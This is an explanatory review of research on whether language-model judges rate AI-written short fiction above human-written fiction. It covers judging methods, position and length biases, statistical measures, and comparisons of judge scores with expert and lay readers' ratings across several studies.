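# Do language-model judges rate AI-written fiction above human-written fiction?

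## What a model judge is, and what it means to rate AI fiction above human fiction

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next in a text and choosing among them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People first used these models to write, but since about 2023 researchers and companies have also used them to grade essays, answers and short stories. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and others adopted the name.

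A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare texts. A generator is the language model that wrote a machine-written text. Model judges now rank generators on public leaderboards for creative writing, and developers use their scores to train new generators. Researchers have reported several experiments in which these judges gave machine-written fiction higher marks than human work that skilled readers rated as equal or better. In other experiments, the judges showed no such preference.

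### From prompt to verdict

Most model judges work from a prompt, the text a user gives the model. Yang and Jin (2024), in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, say it usually contains an instruction, the criteria, the story, and sometimes the writing prompt the story answers or another story for reference. Typical criteria are coherence, character development, interestingness and surprise. The model generates a reply, and a few lines of code extract the verdict.

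In direct scoring, the judge gives one text a number on a scale. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, did this with wording meant for people. They gave several models a short instruction, a story fragment and a question, such as how enjoyable the fragment was on a scale from 1 to 5, and extracted the number from the reply. Three English teachers answered the same questions about the same fragments. Later work often scores several criteria separately. *LLM Review* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including character depth and speculative logic, and averaged three runs per story to even out variation. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering a scoring rubric alone changed which candidate came top on 15 to 41% of prompts.

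In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used a minimal version in which the prompt gave a writing task and two very short stories, A and B, and stopped just before the letter naming the "more creative" one. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because model judges tend to favour one position regardless of the text in it. This bias can be strong. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two nearly identical chatbot answers and swapped them, GPT-4 returned the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in under 24%.

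Pairwise comparison can detect differences too small to change a score on a five-point scale, and *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites evidence that it tracks human preferences more closely than direct scoring does. However, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items compared. And because the better of two bad stories still wins, a win doesn't show how good a story is.

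A model can return a verdict in the right format without being a competent judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini also paired intact stories with the same words in random order. All seven of their judges passed this check when asked which story was better. When asked which was "more creative", every judge that had been through post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant) failed, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. These were small models, well below the size of leading commercial ones.

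### Why fiction goes to model judges at all

Unlike a mathematics problem, a story has no answer key. Yang and Jin point out that most story-generation tasks have no standard result to check against, and Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, advise against pursuing a single general benchmark for "narrative quality". Skilled readers don't provide a standard either. When Chiang and Lee's three teachers rated how enjoyable the human-written stories were, their agreement was 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

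So the only standard available is the judgment of several readers, which is slow and expensive to collect. Chiang and Lee paid $140 for one teacher to rate 200 stories. A model did the same for less than $5 and finished in hours, while recruiting the teachers and collecting their ratings took over a week. The difference matters even more in training, where every story the generator writes needs a score. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small story-writing model on a judge's scores and spent about $60 on the judge for a whole run. At the teacher's rate, $60 would pay for fewer than 90 ratings.

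A biased judge also does the most damage in training, because the generator learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly. When Rajendhran and colleagues optimised models on their rubric's positive criteria, the models produced "systematically purple prose", so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that judges preferred a model's version of an academic paper section to the expert human original in 63.5 to 84.6% of comparisons, and warned that training on such a grader "will only encourage more slop". That test did not use fiction, but the mechanism would be the same.

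### Baselines, readers and gaps

The human baseline is the human-written texts that an experiment compares with the machine-written ones. These may be forum posts, student exercises or stories from a literary magazine, and a result holds only for that kind of writing.

An expert reader is a human rater with training in writing, literature or creativity scoring. Studies define experts differently. Chiang and Lee counted certified English teachers because they mark essays for a living, while other studies recruit published authors. A lay reader has no such training and often comes from an online platform that pays by the task. The distinction matters because the two groups can disagree. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that online workers tend to judge such text more by its form than its content.

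In a blind rating, nobody tells the rater whether a person or a model wrote the text. A model judge rates blind when its prompt doesn't label the text as human or AI. Blinding removes only the label, so a reader who knows what chatbot prose is like may still guess the source.

The judge gap is the model judge's mean score for the machine-written texts minus its mean score for the human-written texts. The reader gap is the same difference in human readers' scores. A positive gap means the machine-written texts scored higher. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, the machine-written stories came from GPT-2, a weak generator by later standards. The teachers gave them 2.59 for enjoyment and gave the human-written stories 3.78, a reader gap of −1.19. The judge gap was −0.85 with ChatGPT as the judge and −0.15 with text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model.

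The difference between a judge's scores for AI and human stories is more informative than either score alone, because scores vary with the model and the prompt. For the same human-written stories, text-davinci-003 gave an average enjoyment score of 3.99 and ChatGPT gave 2.44. When Chiang and Lee added one line telling text-davinci-003 that it was a human worker hired to rate stories, its mean relevance score for the GPT-2 stories rose from 4.02 to 4.25. Its scores for the human-written stories also rose, so the GPT-2 stories went from 0.38 points below them to 0.30 below.

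Pairwise comparison measures a judge's preference by the share of pairs in which it picks the machine-written text, rather than by a difference in mean scores. A share of 50% means no preference. The judge's share is then compared with that of human readers on the same pairs.

### Three statistical ideas

Raw gaps between average scores mislead when one rater uses the whole scale and another gives almost every story a 4. The standardised difference, or Cohen's d, corrects for this by dividing the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Using the means and standard deviations that Chiang and Lee report for enjoyment, the preference for human-written stories is about 1.0 for the teachers, 1.1 for ChatGPT and 0.4 for text-davinci-003. ChatGPT's raw gap was smaller than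 the teachers', but its preference was slightly stronger relative to the spread of its scores. Averages of several ratings vary less than single ratings, so a study that averages ratings before calculating d will report a larger d for the same texts.

Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of a set of texts, whatever numbers they use. It runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Chiang and Lee used a version called Kendall's tau, which is based on how many of the possible pairs of stories both raters put in the same order. For enjoyment of the human-written stories, the tau between the teachers' ratings and text-davinci-003's was 0.19. Leaving ties aside, they agreed on the order of about 60 pairs in 100, compared with 50 expected by chance.

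This kind of agreement does not rule out a bias towards machine-written stories. Chiang and Lee computed the correlation separately within each source, so adding a full point to the judge's score for every machine-written story would not change their figures. Agreement rates on pairs of texts bear on the judge gap only if the pairs set machine-written texts against human-written ones. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found that the best ready-made judge matched human preferences between Reddit stories 73% of the time.

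A ceiling effect occurs when scores crowd at the top of the scale, which hides real differences. A judge that gives a competent story the top score of 5 cannot score a superb one higher. Text-davinci-003's marks for how well the sentences fitted together may show this effect. The teachers gave 4.29 to the human-written stories and 3.19 to those by GPT-2, a gap of 1.10, while the model gave 4.54 and 4.26, a gap of 0.28.

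### What a positive judge gap can mean

Suppose a judge gives a set of machine-written stories an average of 4.4 out of 5 and a set of human-written stories 4.0. The judge gap is +0.4. This gap could mean that the judge is biased towards machines, or that the machine-written stories are better. In the first three rows of this invented example, the judge's scores are the same and only the human readers' opinions differ. In the last row, the judge's scores change too.

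| Pattern | Judge: machine | Judge: human | Judge gap | Readers: machine | Readers: human | Reader gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| Exaggeration | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| Agreement | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | +0.4 |
| High marks for everything | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | −0.8 |

In a reversal, the judge ranks the machine-written stories first and readers rank them last. This would justify the strongest version of the complaint about model judges. In an exaggeration, readers slightly prefer the machine-written stories and the judge strongly prefers them. A leaderboard would still get the order right but would overstate the lead. In agreement, the judge's preference matches that of readers, whether for human-written or machine-written stories. If both prefer the machine-written stories, a headline saying that AI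 judges prefer AI fiction would be true, but it would omit that readers prefer it too.

The judge that gives everything high marks is lenient but shows no preference for either source. Its scores exceed the readers' by 1.8 points for machine-written stories and 1.0 for human-written ones, because the readers rated the machine-written stories lower. Someone who looked only at its 4.8 for machine-written fiction could easily mistake this leniency for a preference.

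The table assumes that the judge's and readers' marks are equally spread out. If the judge's standard deviation were 0.4 and the readers' 1.0, the two equal gaps in the agreement row would become standardised differences of 1.0 and 0.4, and the judge would appear to exaggerate the gap. A gap of +0.4 could also easily be due to chance in a small sample. With only ten AI stories and ten human stories, and a standard deviation of one point, its standard error is about 0.45.

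### What a fair test needs

People and generators should write to the same prompts. Otherwise, the comparison mixes differences in skill with differences in subject. This is hard to arrange when the human stories already exist. Rajendhran and colleagues took theirs from published anthologies and had a model work backwards from each story to a prompt that might have produced it. The generator then writes to that prompt, which the human author never had.

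The texts should be of similar length, because some judges favor longer texts. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 chatbot answers by restating a list they already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version better 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Neither the judge nor the human readers should know which texts are AI-written. To establish the quality of the human baseline, a study should report who wrote the texts, how experienced the writers were, and whether an editor chose the texts. The same gap between a judge's ratings of AI and human fiction means something different if the human writers were hurried amateurs than if they were prize-winning authors.

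Human readers have to rate the same texts the judge rated, because the rows of the table cannot be told apart without a reader gap. Three teachers agreed so little on single stories that the minimum is several readers per text and a good number of texts.

Finally, a study should use more than one judge, because the result can depend on which model is chosen. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes a panel of different models, partly because a judge may favour writing by its own model family. Chiang and Lee had four models rate the same 400 stories. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 clearly preferred the human-written ones, as the teachers did, while two weaker models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference.

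## Five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 models

Psychologists who study creativity often give people three cue words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*, and a few minutes to write a very short story containing all three. Several experiments on language models take their cue words from *Divergent Semantic Integration (DSI)* (Johnson and colleagues, 2023). Some sets contain words with related meanings (*petrol*, *diesel*, *pump*), and others contain words that rarely go together (*gloom*, *payment*, *exist*). The task suits tests of model judges because people and language models can write from the same prompt, and a few hundred stories this short cost little to rate.

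In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) asked 60 people and 60 language models to write five-sentence stories, then collected scores from expert readers, lay readers and model judges. The experts rated the human-written stories well above the machine-written ones. The model judges favored the machine-written stories by an even wider margin, and the lay readers also rated those stories higher.

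### The writers and their stories

The human writers were adults living in the UK who spoke fluent English and had finished secondary school. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and did not look for experienced writers. They removed one person who ignored the instructions. The 60 models differed in size, training data and architecture.

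People and models received the same instructions to write a creative story of at most five sentences, use the cue words in unconventional ways and avoid the most obvious plot. For *stamp*, *letter* and *send*, that plot was stamping a letter and sending it. Each writer wrote one story for each of four sets of cue words, about 480 in total. The researchers discarded stories with fewer than three or more than seven sentences, which left 431.

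Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a close variant of the task in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*. Two stories from that study, both written for the words *stamp*, *letter* and *send*, illustrate the material. In the person's story, a kidnapper cuts out letters for a ransom note, stamps the envelope and puts it in his outbox. Then he notices that he has written his real return address on it and will have to start again. The story by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 opens "In a quaint village nestled among rolling hills", where an elderly woman believes that every letter carries a piece of the sender's soul. She receives a stamp from her long-lost love, sticks it on her latest letter and hopes that her words will reunite them.

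All four human raters gave the ransom story 5 out of 5. GPT-3.5 rated each story four times and gave this one an average of 3.25. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave it 2.5. GPT-3.5 gave a 5 to the village story it had written.

The village opening is typical of machine-written stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues counted repeated five-word phrases and found "in the heart of the" 33 times and "in the heart of a" 20 times in the machine-written stories. The most common five-word phrases in the human-written stories appeared twice each.

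### What the three groups of raters preferred

The experts were two research assistants, both psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience. They scored all 431 stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They were not told the answers and had no other part in the study.

The lay readers were 96 people from Prolific with the same general background as the human writers. To save money, the researchers gave them only 273 of the stories and collected five ratings for each. The judges were Claude, Google's Gemini and GPT-4, which scored all 431 stories on the same questions. The researchers averaged the two experts' scores and, separately, the three judges' scores. The lay readers' ratings varied more, so the researchers used the median of the five ratings for each story to keep one eccentric reader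 from shifting the result.

| Raters | Stories rated | Creativity, human-written | Creativity, machine-written | Gap | Correct guesses of author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 431 | 3.58 | 2.33 | −1.25 | 94% |
| 96 lay readers | 273 | 2.45 | 3.65 | +1.20 | 81% |
| Three model judges | 431 | 2.41 | 4.26 | +1.85 | 71% |

The language-model judges reversed the experts' ranking. They scored the machine-written stories 1.93 points higher than the experts did and the human-written stories 1.17 points lower, so general leniency cannot explain the reversal.

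The judges seem to have favoured the machine-written stories more than the lay readers did. Both groups gave the human-written stories almost the same average, about 2.4, but the judges scored the machine-written stories 0.61 higher than the lay readers did. This comparison is rougher because the lay readers rated fewer stories and the researchers summarised their scores differently.

The judges also agreed with one another more than the people did. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters give the same stories the same scores. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for the judges, from 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and from 0.43 to 0.71 for the lay readers, depending on the question. The judges agreed much less about whether a person or a model had written each story, with a correlation of 0.43.

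Some of that agreement probably comes from the gap itself. If three judges all score one half of a collection nearly two points above the other half, their scores will correlate strongly even if they disagree about which stories are best within each half. Agreement was lower in two studies that had models score stories from a single source. In *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research* (Kurry, Delichte and colleagues, 2026), two language models scored stories by 60 students, and their agreement was 0.67. In *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks* (2024), three separate ChatGPT conversations scored stories by ChatGPT from 1 to 7, and their scores did not correlate significantly with one another. Both studies used other tasks and scoring rules, so they do not prove that the gap inflated agreement here. But 0.86 to 0.94 should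 not be taken as the judges' agreement about individual human-written stories.

### Which features went with high scores

To find out what the raters were responding to, Ismayilzada and colleagues computed measurements for every story and used them to predict the scores.

One measurement is semantic diversity, which is how much a story differs in meaning from the others written on the same cue words. A program converts each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two stories is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so similar stories have a distance close to 0. A story's semantic diversity is its average distance from all the others in its set.

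Novelty starts from the words within a story. The program takes the content words, measures the distance in meaning between every pair and averages the results. Call this average D. The novelty score compares a story's D with the D of the whole collection:

novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a story scores as novel if its words are either unusually close in meaning or unusually far apart. This score does not closely match what a reader would call a new idea.

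To measure surprise, the program calculates D for each sentence and averages the change from one sentence to the next. Linguistic complexity covers several simpler measurements, including the number of different words, the length of words and sentences, a standard readability score and the depth of the grammar. The people's stories scored higher on diversity, novelty and surprise, and the models' stories scored higher on complexity.

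The next step is a regression, which finds the weighted sum of these measurements that best predicts the scores:

score = a + b₁ × (unique words) + b₂ × (semantic diversity) + b₃ × (novelty) + … + error

Each weight b is the estimated change in the score when one measurement rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If b₁ is positive, a story with more unique words tends to score higher than one that matches it on every other measurement. Fitting the equation separately to the experts' scores and the judges' scores gives two sets of weights to compare.

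The experts tended to give higher scores to stories with more semantic diversity, meaning those that differed more from the rest. The language-model judges' scores fell with semantic diversity and novelty and rose with the number of unique words. The lay readers' scores also followed linguistic complexity, including the number of words.

These weights do not show that the judges rated stories higher because of their length or similarity. The machine-written stories had more unique words and resembled one another more, so a judge that rated them higher for an unrelated reason, such as smooth grammar, could produce the same pattern of weights. Running the regression separately on the human-written and machine-written stories would show whether a judge also preferred the wordier of two human-written stories.

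Semantic diversity raises a further difficulty because it depends on the other stories in the set. A judge that receives one story per prompt cannot detect that dozens of other models also set their stories "in the heart of" somewhere. The two experts, who read all 431 stories, would almost certainly have noticed. Each lay reader saw only about 14 stories on average (273 stories with five ratings each, shared among 96 people). The experts may therefore have given the machine-written stories lower ratings partly because they had read so many similar ones. Such similarity would be a fair criticism of the 60 models as a group, but criticizing it is different from judging an individual story uncreative.

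The researchers note that the experts' ratings generally agree with the automatic measurements, but this agreement is only limited support for the ratings. A measurement that gives higher scores to stories that differ from the others will give low scores to 60 models that write alike, however good each story is on its own. Similar measurements also match human opinion only loosely. Johnson and colleagues tested their own score, which is based on distances between a story's words, on 133 longer student stories, and the best version had a correlation of 0.35 with trained raters' originality scores.

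### Weak points in the comparison

The reversal depends on two expert raters. With 431 stories, there is little doubt that they preferred the human-written ones, but two people are a very small sample of expert readers. They came from the same profession and may have shared tastes that novelists or editors do not, a possibility that their agreement with each other cannot rule out. If the study had used only the lay readers, it would have concluded that people and model judges both prefer machine-written stories.

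The experts' ratings were also only formally blind. The researchers had asked them to guess each story's author, so they knew that some stories came from models, and they guessed correctly 94% of the time. If they disliked machine writing on principle, they could have marked it down. The lay readers' results count somewhat against this explanation. Those readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still gave the machine-written stories higher scores, so recognising a model's work does not automatically lower a reader's opinion of it. The experts, as graduate students who write, may feel more strongly about machine writing, though.

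The machine-written stories were also longer than the human-written ones. The instructions limited the number of sentences but not words, so a generator could follow them and still write far more than a person by putting many clauses in each sentence. The researchers could have removed this difference by setting a word limit or comparing only stories of similar length. Without such a check, some unknown part of the judge gap may be a preference for longer text, which some judges also showed when Zheng and colleagues padded chatbot answers.

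Amateurs wrote the human stories for an online study, so the result does not extend to published fiction. Their stories might also have been worse than the models', which would explain the result. Only the two experts' scores are evidence against that explanation, which is another reason the finding depends so heavily on them.

The judges were models available in 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The +1.85 is an average across three judges, so it doesn't show how much the size of their preferences varied. One very large gap and two moderate ones could produce the same figure.

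### The same task without a gap

Before this experiment, Orwig, Edenbaum and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of task in *The Language of Creativity* and found no significant difference between human-written and machine-written stories. They collected 600 stories from people and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and later added 120 by GPT-4. Lay readers and GPT-4 rated the stories. Both used a scale from 1 (very uncreative) to 5 (very creative), according to Orwig and Schacter's *Let Me Tell You a Story*, a short account for general readers. GPT-4's scores correlated positively with the lay readers' scores.

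The study was large enough to detect a gap like the later one of 1.85. If people wrote half of the 600 stories and models wrote the other half, and the scores had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.08, so even a gap of 0.3 would have been obvious.

The results most likely differ because the stories changed, and a change in the judge is unlikely to be the main reason. Both studies used GPT-4, although OpenAI released several versions under that name. Lay readers' opinions also differed between the studies in the same direction as the model judges', with no preference in the earlier study and a gap of +1.20 in the later one.

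There are good reasons why they might have. GPT-3 was older and weaker than most of the 60 models in the later study. Orwig and colleagues also used one model at a time and got variety by changing its temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Ismayilzada and colleagues object that this treats one model at different settings as if it were a group of different people. Ismayilzada and colleagues' instructions were also more demanding, because they ruled out the obvious plot and asked for unconventional uses of the cue words. A model may respond to such a request with more elaborate prose, while a person writing four stories for a small payment may do less to meet it.

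None of this easily explains the results for the GPT-4 stories, since GPT-4 was a strong generator for its time. Differences in prompt and length may matter more for those stories. Having the three later judges score the earlier stories would separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the judges. Adding expert readers would also help, because the earlier study had none and its result can be compared with only two of the three rows in the table above.

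### A judge from 2025

Haim and colleagues come closest to repeating the experiment with a newer judge. They took their human-written stories from the data of Johnson and colleagues, who had paid 153 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another online work platform, $5 each to write seven stories of four to six sentences. The writers had four minutes per story. Four human raters scored the stories, and Haim and colleagues kept the 997 that all four had rated.

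They then had GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released in 2025, write 1,071 stories each from the same cue words. Each model rated the human-written stories and its own from 1 to 5, four times each, without being told who had written them. Both models rated their own stories higher. GPT-3.5 gave many of the human-written stories a 1 or a 2 but never scored its own that low.

Haim and colleagues describe Sonnet 3.7's preference as slight. They do not give average scores, but the ratings can be roughly reconstructed from their report of how well a classifier predicted them. Sonnet 3.7 gave a 4 or 5 in about 86% of its ratings of its own stories and roughly 60% of its ratings of the human-written ones, and that difference of some 26 percentage points is not trivial. For GPT-3.5, the figures are about 95% and 15%. Sonnet 3.7's preference was much weaker than GPT-3.5's, mostly because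 it rated the human-written stories higher.

Length does not explain Sonnet 3.7's preference for machine-written stories, since Sonnet's own stories averaged 54 words, against 71 for the human-written ones and 121 for GPT-3.5's. Among the human-written stories, though, longer ones tended to get higher marks from both GPT-3.5 and the human raters. Word count was the best single predictor of the human raters' scores, even though they had been told not to focus too much on length.

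The researchers had expected Sonnet 3.7, the newer model, to agree with people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, but it agreed less. On the human-written stories, Kendall's tau with the human raters was 0.29 for GPT-3.5, which means it put about 65 in 100 pairs of stories in the same order as the raters did. For Sonnet 3.7 it was 0.15, or about 57 pairs in 100. All four human raters gave full marks to 15 of the stories. GPT-3.5 gave these an average of 3.2, and Sonnet 3.7 gave them an average of 3.7. Some drop was inevitable because the stories were chosen for their perfect scores, which a second rating can't exceed, but Sonnet 3.7 gave several of them less than 3, including the one about the kidnapper and his return address.

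This is only a partial replication. No people rated the machine-written stories, so the judges' preference can't be compared with human readers'. Neither model rated the other's stories, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 3.7 rates machine-written stories higher in general or only its own. The 2024 experiment is more informative on this point because its three judges scored stories by 60 different models.

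## Stories written to Reddit prompts

Much of the research on longer stories uses human-written stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts as its baseline. One user posts a premise, such as a mirror that should show you beside your future soulmate but shows you alone, and others reply with stories of a few hundred words. In 2018, Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin published a large collection of these premises and stories, now known as the WritingPrompts corpus.

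When weak models wrote the AI stories, the better language-model judges rated the human-written stories higher, as people did. In two studies with stronger models, the judges rated the AI stories higher. Only one of these studies asked people to rate the same stories, and those readers showed little preference between the two sources.

### The forum and its writers

Chiang and Lee treated every story in the corpus as human-written because the forum forbids AI-written stories. The corpus also predates chatbots, which is better evidence that people wrote the stories.

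Anyone can post a story, and the quality varies widely. The forum has 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories, according to Fein and colleagues, who used it to build LitBench. They read 50 pairs of stories in which one had clearly more upvotes (readers' votes of approval) than the other. The more popular stories often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. The researchers found many of the less popular ones dry, and some hard to finish because of confusing plots or strange word choices. One science-fiction story had too many characters for its length and kept switching point of view. The researchers had already removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, so the quality probably varies even more across the whole forum.

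Upvotes are a rough guide to quality. In the pairs that Fein and colleagues first assembled, the longer story had more upvotes 65% of the time. Stories posted early also have more time to collect votes.

The English teachers in Chiang and Lee's experiment also gave the Reddit stories very mixed marks for relevance to their prompts, with an average of 3.35 out of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.48. Some of that spread comes from the teachers, who barely agreed with one another on this question. Even so, a forum writer who uses a prompt as a loose starting point will lose marks for relevance to a generator that follows it closely.

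The outcome of a comparison depends on how researchers choose the human-written stories. A random sample includes a lot of weak work, while a sample of the most upvoted stories leaves most of it out.

### From GPT-2 to newer generators

Chiang and Lee generated the AI stories with GPT-2, which they had trained further on the WritingPrompts corpus. The teachers, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT each rated the human-written stories higher on all four questions. ChatGPT's widest gap was for relevance, where it rated GPT-2's stories 1.27 points lower. For grammar it rated them 0.85 points lower, while the teachers rated them only 0.20 points lower. One teacher objected that ChatGPT counted punctuation mistakes as grammatical errors, which she did not.

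So these early judges did not favour machine-written text as such. Chiang and Lee did notice that ChatGPT tended to give low enjoyment scores to violent or impolite stories, probably because OpenAI had trained it to avoid harmful replies. This could lower the scores of Reddit writers in particular, because dark humour does well on the forum. One of the popular stories that amused Fein and colleagues came close to obscenity. Nobody has measured how much this tendency lowers the scores of human-written stories.

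The ranking of human and AI stories changed when better models wrote the AI stories. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, started with HANNA, a set of 1,056 stories written to WritingPrompts premises by Reddit users and by older models such as GPT-2. Human raters had already scored these stories on relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The researchers added stories by five newer open models and had model judges score all the stories from 1 to 5. They report the scores by source for two judges, StableBeluga-13B and a version of Mistral-7B, both small models that also wrote some of the new stories. The table gives each judge's average scores across the six criteria for the human writers, the five newer models and two of the older ones.

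| Writer of the stories | Score from StableBeluga-13B | Score from Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 3.42 | 3.46 |
| Platypus2-70B | 4.01 | 3.93 |
| Llama-30B | 4.08 | 3.92 |
| StableBeluga-13B | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.95 | 3.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.95 | 3.83 |
| GPT-2 (older) | 2.63 | 2.64 |
| HINT (older) | 1.49 | 2.15 |

Both judges still rated GPT-2's stories about 0.8 lower than the Reddit users' stories. They rated every newer generator's stories higher than the Reddit users', by 0.42 to 0.66 with StableBeluga as the judge and by 0.37 to 0.47 with Mistral.

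The gaps were widest for relevance and coherence and narrowest for complexity. StableBeluga, for example, gave the Reddit stories 3.37 for relevance and the newer models' stories between 4.06 and 4.19. The judges may therefore have preferred the models' stories partly because they followed the premise more faithfully, which is a real difference between the stories.

Chhun and colleagues conclude that the newer models write short stories at least as well as people do. But no human rater scored the newer models' stories, so the conclusion relies entirely on the judges. The researchers defend this with the older stories, which people did rate. They averaged the scores for each writer (each model, plus the Reddit users) and compared the judge's ranking of the writers with the human raters' ranking. With StableBeluga as the judge, Kendall's tau was 0.70, close to the 0.73 for a single human rater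 against the average of all the raters. On individual stories, tau was only 0.25.

A judge can reach that 0.70 by distinguishing incoherent generators from passable ones. Choosing between a fluent model and an amateur with a good idea is harder, and the older stories include very few such comparisons. It remains unclear whether the positive gap reflects bias or a fair judgment.

The study offers some evidence against simple self-preference. Among the stories by the five newer models, StableBeluga gave its own the lowest average score. Mistral scored its own about the same as those of the two largest models. Chhun and colleagues also checked whether the generators had seen the corpus in training. In a sample of 1,000 human-written stories, their test flagged 0.8% to 10.1% as probably seen, depending on the model, so copying is unlikely to explain the high scores.

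### One hundred stories from each source

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and a model judge rate the same stories. They drew 100 human-written stories at random from the corpus. They also drew 100 other premises and gave 20 each to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

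The judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions. The researchers prompted it separately for each dimension, because in early tests its scores for different dimensions were too similar when it gave them all in one reply. They repeated the whole process three times.

The human readers were 115 volunteers, including professors, students and people outside universities. A website showed them one random story at a time, and they could stop whenever they liked. Together they submitted 441 evaluations on the same eleven dimensions. Neither the readers nor the judge was told who had written a story.

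The authenticity dimension measures whether the text has a personal voice or seems mechanical. Elaboration is richness of detail, and flexibility is the ability to connect different ideas or viewpoints. Novelty refers to the central idea, and originality is the avoidance of clichés. Usefulness is whether the story is a valid response to the request.

| Dimension | Judge: human-written | Judge: machine-written | Judge gap | Readers: human-written | Readers: machine-written | Reader gap |
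|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 4.42 | 4.97 | +0.55 | 3.27 | 3.50 | +0.23 |
| Effectiveness | 4.61 | 5.00 | +0.39 | 3.32 | 3.48 | +0.16 |
| Elaboration | 4.86 | 5.00 | +0.14 | 3.17 | 3.54 | +0.37 |
| Fluency | 4.43 | 5.00 | +0.57 | 3.44 | 3.63 | +0.19 |
| Flexibility | 4.34 | 4.98 | +0.64 | 3.04 | 3.23 | +0.19 |
| Novelty | 4.20 | 4.90 | +0.70 | 3.03 | 3.18 | +0.15 |
| Originality | 4.68 | 5.00 | +0.32 | 3.13 | 3.18 | +0.05 |
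| Surprise | 4.77 | 4.90 | +0.13 | 3.20 | 3.07 | −0.13 |
| Usefulness | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.54 | 3.03 | 3.12 | +0.09 |
| Value | 4.65 | 5.00 | +0.35 | 2.90 | 3.08 | +0.18 |
| Overall creativity | 4.90 | 5.00 | +0.10 | 3.16 | 3.27 | +0.11 |

The judge scored the machine-written stories higher on all eleven dimensions, and every difference was statistically significant. The readers also scored them higher on ten, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were significant. With eleven tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would be unsurprising. The authenticity result is still striking, because readers found the machine-written stories less mechanical or artificial than the human-written ones.

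On nine dimensions, the judge gap is larger than the reader gap. The average gap is +0.40 for the judge and +0.14 for the readers. The judge's scores exaggerate the readers' slight preference, whereas Ismayilzada and colleagues found a reversal with expert readers. The two gaps have opposite signs only on surprise, where the readers' gap of −0.13 could easily be due to chance.

Chance also affects the difference between the judge gap and the reader gap. Treating the four means in each row as independent gives a rough standard error for this difference. The judge gap is clearly larger on novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity, where the difference is more than twice its standard error. On the other five dimensions, it is less certain that the judge gap is larger.

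### How the ceiling shapes the gaps and the p-values

Scores are capped at 5, so the judge gap can't exceed 5 minus the mean score of the human-written stories. That limit is 5 − 4.90 = 0.10 for overall creativity and 5 − 4.86 = 0.14 for elaboration. The judge gave every machine-written story a 5 on both dimensions, so both gaps are at their limit. These are the only two dimensions on which the judge gap does not exceed the reader gap, but because of the cap, the small gaps are not evidence that the judge's preference was as mild as the readers'.

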